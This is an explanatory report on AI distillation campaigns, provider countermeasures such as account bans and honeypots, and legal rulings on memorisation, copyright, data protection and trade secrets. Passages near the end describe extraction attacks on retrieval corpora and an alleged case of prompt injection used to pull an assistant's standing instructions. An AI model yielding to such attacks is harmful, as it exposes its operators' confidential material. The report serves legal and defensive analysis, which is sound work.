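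OpenAI says that it closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. That figure doesn't measure what share of the accounts used for distillation it detects, or whether closing them stops the campaigns. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. In February, Anthropic had described networks in which a new account replaced each one it closed. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all the accounts together.

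Providers cannot see all of the traffic to their models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts and answers with the model's developer. Companies that combine many models behind one API can also hide who sent a request. If a campaign spreads its requests across such services, each provider sees only part of the pattern. Providers have begun to exchange technical signs of these campaigns, and OpenAI now requires companies that resell direct access to its models to get approval first.

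Better protection of one model can push a campaign towards another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's security skills and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. This is some of the best evidence that a defence affected a real campaign.

#### Altering answers and planting false ones

The American agencies recommend that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. In the same advisory, they also warn that the Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic instead has Claude summarise its reasoning for all customers, but gives no figure for how much this reduces the value of a stolen transcript.

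A provider could also set a honeypot, similar to the planted records that can reveal a copied retrieval corpus. It might give suspected accounts an invented name for a programming technique and later test whether a competitor's new model reproduces it. Outsiders could repeat this test, whereas they can't check account records. Anthropic reported no such test in either of its disclosures. The test could miss copying if the distiller filtered out the invented name, or falsely suggest it if a customer had posted the name online. A clear match would show that the competitor's model had learned from the answers, but not how much of its ability came from them.

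## Court and regulatory findings: what counts as a copy or a theft

Copying a text without permission is usually not theft in law. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that bootleg Elvis Presley records weren't "stolen" goods under a federal statute, because infringing a copyright isn't the same as taking someone's property. Most disputes about language models concern copyright, contracts, trade secrets or personal data, and which rule applies depends on what someone copied.

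### Whether memorised text in the parameters is a copy

Courts in Munich and London reached apparently opposite answers a week apart in November 2025.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, by the European Audiovisual Observatory's count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* covers the judgment. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the case concerned only its models 4 and 4o. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the court found that memorised lyrics in a model are already a reproduction under copyright law, and that outputting them in response to simple prompts was a further infringement.

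The EU's text and data mining exception lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has opted out. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that the Munich court accepted that the exception covers training as long as the model doesn't memorise the works. On that reading, a training run could be lawful for most of its texts and unlawful for the few that the model memorised, and the developer couldn't be sure in advance which texts those would be.

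OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision covered only a limited set of lyrics. The company appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the case as under appeal in August 2026.

Frosio (2025), a legal scholar, argues that the court misunderstood machine learning and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. Critics of such rulings argue that the user's prompt may supply much of the output, which researchers can check with a matched comparison. They also argue that a model encodes information about a text without storing it as a database would. No experiment can settle this second point, because it depends on what the law means by a copy.

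The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Stability had trained the model outside the UK, so Getty dropped its claim about training and argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. Judge Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She found that the model's weights are the product of patterns learned in training and "do not store an infringing copy", as the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her.

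However, the law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed the model stored copies of its pictures. Unlike the Munich court, the judge therefore didn't have to weigh extraction evidence against a denial. Her judgment is weak support for the general claim that models contain no copies.

IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this part of the case. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the hearing, which is due in November 2026. A central question is whether a model has to store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If it doesn't, British law could apply to models that have memorised nothing, going further than the Munich court did.

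### The extraction evidence against Suno

GEMA also sued Suno, which generates songs from written requests, and won most of its case on 31 July 2026. The ruling concerns music, but it is the clearest judgment of 2026 to rely on extraction evidence.

Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) describes how GEMA's staff and lawyers obtained the evidence by entering a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that a matching melody could only have come from the model, because the same words could be set to entirely different music.

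The testers entered the same prompt repeatedly for each song, 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and made 338 attempts across the six songs. Suno's generator returns two recordings per attempt. GEMA said that it then submitted the clearest example of infringement for each song, and that the other prompts had also produced infringing outputs.

Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results. The court found that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the input and the probabilities stay the same. It held that one output per song was enough. It also refused to commission an expert opinion, because Suno had neither addressed the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation.

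Repetition increases the chance of finding a coincidental match, even though the court was right that it doesn't change the model's probabilities. Suppose an unrelated melody had a 1% chance of sounding close enough to the original. Among 352 recordings, the chance of at least one such match would be $1 - 0.99^{352}$, or about 97%. A coincidental match over a long stretch of melody is far less likely than 1%, so memorisation is still the best explanation. GEMA could have strengthened its case at little expense by running the same test with songs written after the model's training.

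The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* questions the court's description of the prompts as simple and open-ended, because GEMA entered the complete lyrics. Their use is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of what ordinary users receive, but it is a weaker objection to the finding that the model contained the melodies, since the lyrics don't include them.

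According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a recognisable copy. It ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in models in Germany and to stop using them for training in the United States. Suno had kept its model on servers in Germany to give German users faster responses, which put a copy within the country. The judgment was not yet final when CMS summarised it.

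### Missing proof of output in the American cases

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether the use of copyrighted books for language models was "fair" under American copyright law. In both cases, the writers who sued had no proof that the models gave users substantial parts of their books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the writers who sued didn't claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books, and noted that Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users. He found that training was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He added that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest payment in this field, to settle claims over how it had acquired the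 books rather than over anything its model revealed.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert used prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce their training text. None of the models produced more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books, and Judge Vince Chhabria considered that too little to matter. He ruled for Meta mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't presented enough evidence that the models harmed the market for their work. He also stressed that the decision bound only the 13 authors who had sued.

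That limit matters because the finding fits the research on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but would be badly wrong for the first Harry Potter novel, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised.

A court establishes facts between two parties on the evidence they chose to bring, and it may never test a point that both sides accept. OpenAI accepted that it had trained on the lyrics, Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies, and Judge Alsup assumed memorisation without deciding whether it had occurred. GEMA also picked famous songs, which models are especially likely to memorise, rather than a random sample. A ruling in its favour can prove that a model contained a particular song, but the number of such rulings doesn't measure how common leakage is.

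### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, whether or not anyone owns the wording. If a trained model contains such information, its developer needs a legal basis for keeping and using that information. If the model is anonymous, the EU's data protection rules don't apply to the model itself.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to adopt that as a general rule. In its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, it said that regulators must assess each model that a developer has trained on personal data. The model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

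- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical methods
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The assessment must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists resistance to membership inference, reproduction of training data and reconstruction attacks among the evidence that regulators can examine. They can also examine how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and its records of all this work.

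An extraction test can therefore disprove anonymity more easily than it can prove it. If an outsider can extract one real, memorised phone number from the model with little effort, that is strong evidence against the developer. A failed attack supports the developer only if it was about as good as the attacks others are likely to try. A single failed test is weak evidence, because a combination of attacks can extract much more than one attack alone.

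The Board set no numerical limit. If a model produces someone's address once in a million attempts, a regulator still has to decide whether anyone is reasonably likely to make a million attempts. The answer also depends on who has access to the model. A filter may make leaks through an API very unlikely, but it offers no protection once the developer publishes the weights.

The question of anonymity is much simpler for a retrieval corpus, because nobody has to prove that a model memorised anything. The electronics retailer's support tickets contain customers' names and complaints in readable form, so they are personal data however well the assistant resists extraction. If a stranger obtains them, the retailer normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

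### Why copyright rarely protects behaviour

Copyright may not cover the answers a company collects when it distils a rival's model. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Copyright also doesn't cover ideas, systems or methods of operation, so it doesn't stop someone from imitating how a model solves problems.

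The Thaler case leaves some room for doubt because it concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. An answer that a person has shaped or edited may have a human author, but that author would usually be the customer, which doesn't help the model's provider.

Providers therefore rely on contracts. Their terms typically forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, and a provider that proves a breach doesn't need to own the answers. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the companies accused of large-scale distillation worked largely through resellers and false accounts. The provider would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then enforce a judgment abroad.

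Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. Ordinary answers seem unlikely to qualify, since the provider sells them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate because providers take steps to withhold them.

According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse statute, is a closer fit where distillers used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the statute as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse access they already have. That rule applies more easily to a banned company that returns under a false name than to a paying customer who breaks the terms of service. Prosecutors would still struggle to bring defendants in China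 to court.

For these reasons, Just Security recommends trade restrictions and sanctions over prosecution. The US government can put a company on its export blacklist if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than proof at trial, so a listing would show that officials found the accusations credible, but not how many answers the company took or what its model learned from them.

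The model's parameters are easier to protect in law, but only when someone steals the file that contains them. A provider that guards its weights can normally claim them as a trade secret, and breaking into its servers is itself a crime. Working out part of a layer from the API's answers is closer to reverse engineering, which American trade-secret law permits unless the person also used improper means, though the provider's terms may still forbid it.

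### Documents that a chatbot retrieves from the web

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court treats retrieval and training as separate uses. The Hungarian publisher Like Company says Google used its news articles both to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the court on how to decide the case. The judges often follow such advice but don't have to.

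In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considers the questions about training inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the articles at issue. He is willing to presume, however, that the chatbot used them to answer users' questions. The publisher could therefore get further with its complaint about retrieval than with its complaint about training.

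According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Szpunar would find an infringement if the chatbot got around a paywall or a block on automated visitors, or if its answer followed an article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer needed the original. Repeating the facts would still be allowed.

The publisher's own example probably fails this test. Its article was about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included pool dimensions and critics' objections that were not in the article. Because so much of the summary was invented, it is poor evidence of copying, even if it harms the publisher.

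The opinion concerns public news, where the complaint is against the chatbot's operator. A company whose private documents leak usually runs the assistant itself and complains instead about the person asking the questions. Copyright could help it against someone who copies its manuals word for word, but much less against an attack such as IKEA, which collects facts rather than wording.

### When a private corpus is a trade secret

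Trade-secret law protects information regardless of its wording, so it suits a retrieval corpus better. American and EU law have similar requirements. The information must not be generally known or easy to obtain, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The retailer's warranty terms are published, so they cannot be a trade secret. Its ticket archive could qualify even though each customer knows what is in their own ticket, because EU law can protect a body of information whose individual pieces are known. A competitor could learn from the whole archive which product parts break most often, which no single customer knows.

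What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. The retailer could limit which staff can open the archive, require confidentiality agreements, keep access records and have the system check permissions before retrieval. Its position would be weak if it put the archive in a public assistant's index and relied on an instruction telling the model not to reveal it. Experiments have repeatedly shown that such instructions fail, and a court might decide that the retailer hadn't made a reasonable effort to keep the archive secret.

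The closest guidance on bulk questioning comes from an older case about a database, *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). A website gave free insurance quotes to anyone who asked, and the defendants had a hacker use a program to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. A US appeals court held that even though the quotes were public, taking enough of them could amount to acquiring the secret database behind them by improper means. A retailer could make the same argument against someone who asks its assistant 100,000 questions, but could hardly make it against someone who asks ten.

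EU law also separately protects some databases against the repeated and systematic extraction of small parts, which describes an automated attack on a corpus quite well. But the right protects investment in gathering and checking existing material, so it may not cover documents that a company wrote itself.

At least one company has sued a competitor for allegedly obtaining secrets by questioning a chatbot. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an assistant for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway gained access with someone else's professional credentials and then used prompt injection to extract the assistant's standing instructions. A complaint alone does not prove its allegations, and this one concerns the assistant's instructions, not a retrieval corpus. The use of false credentials would also make the case easier to win than one against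 a competitor who opened an account in its own name and asked questions.
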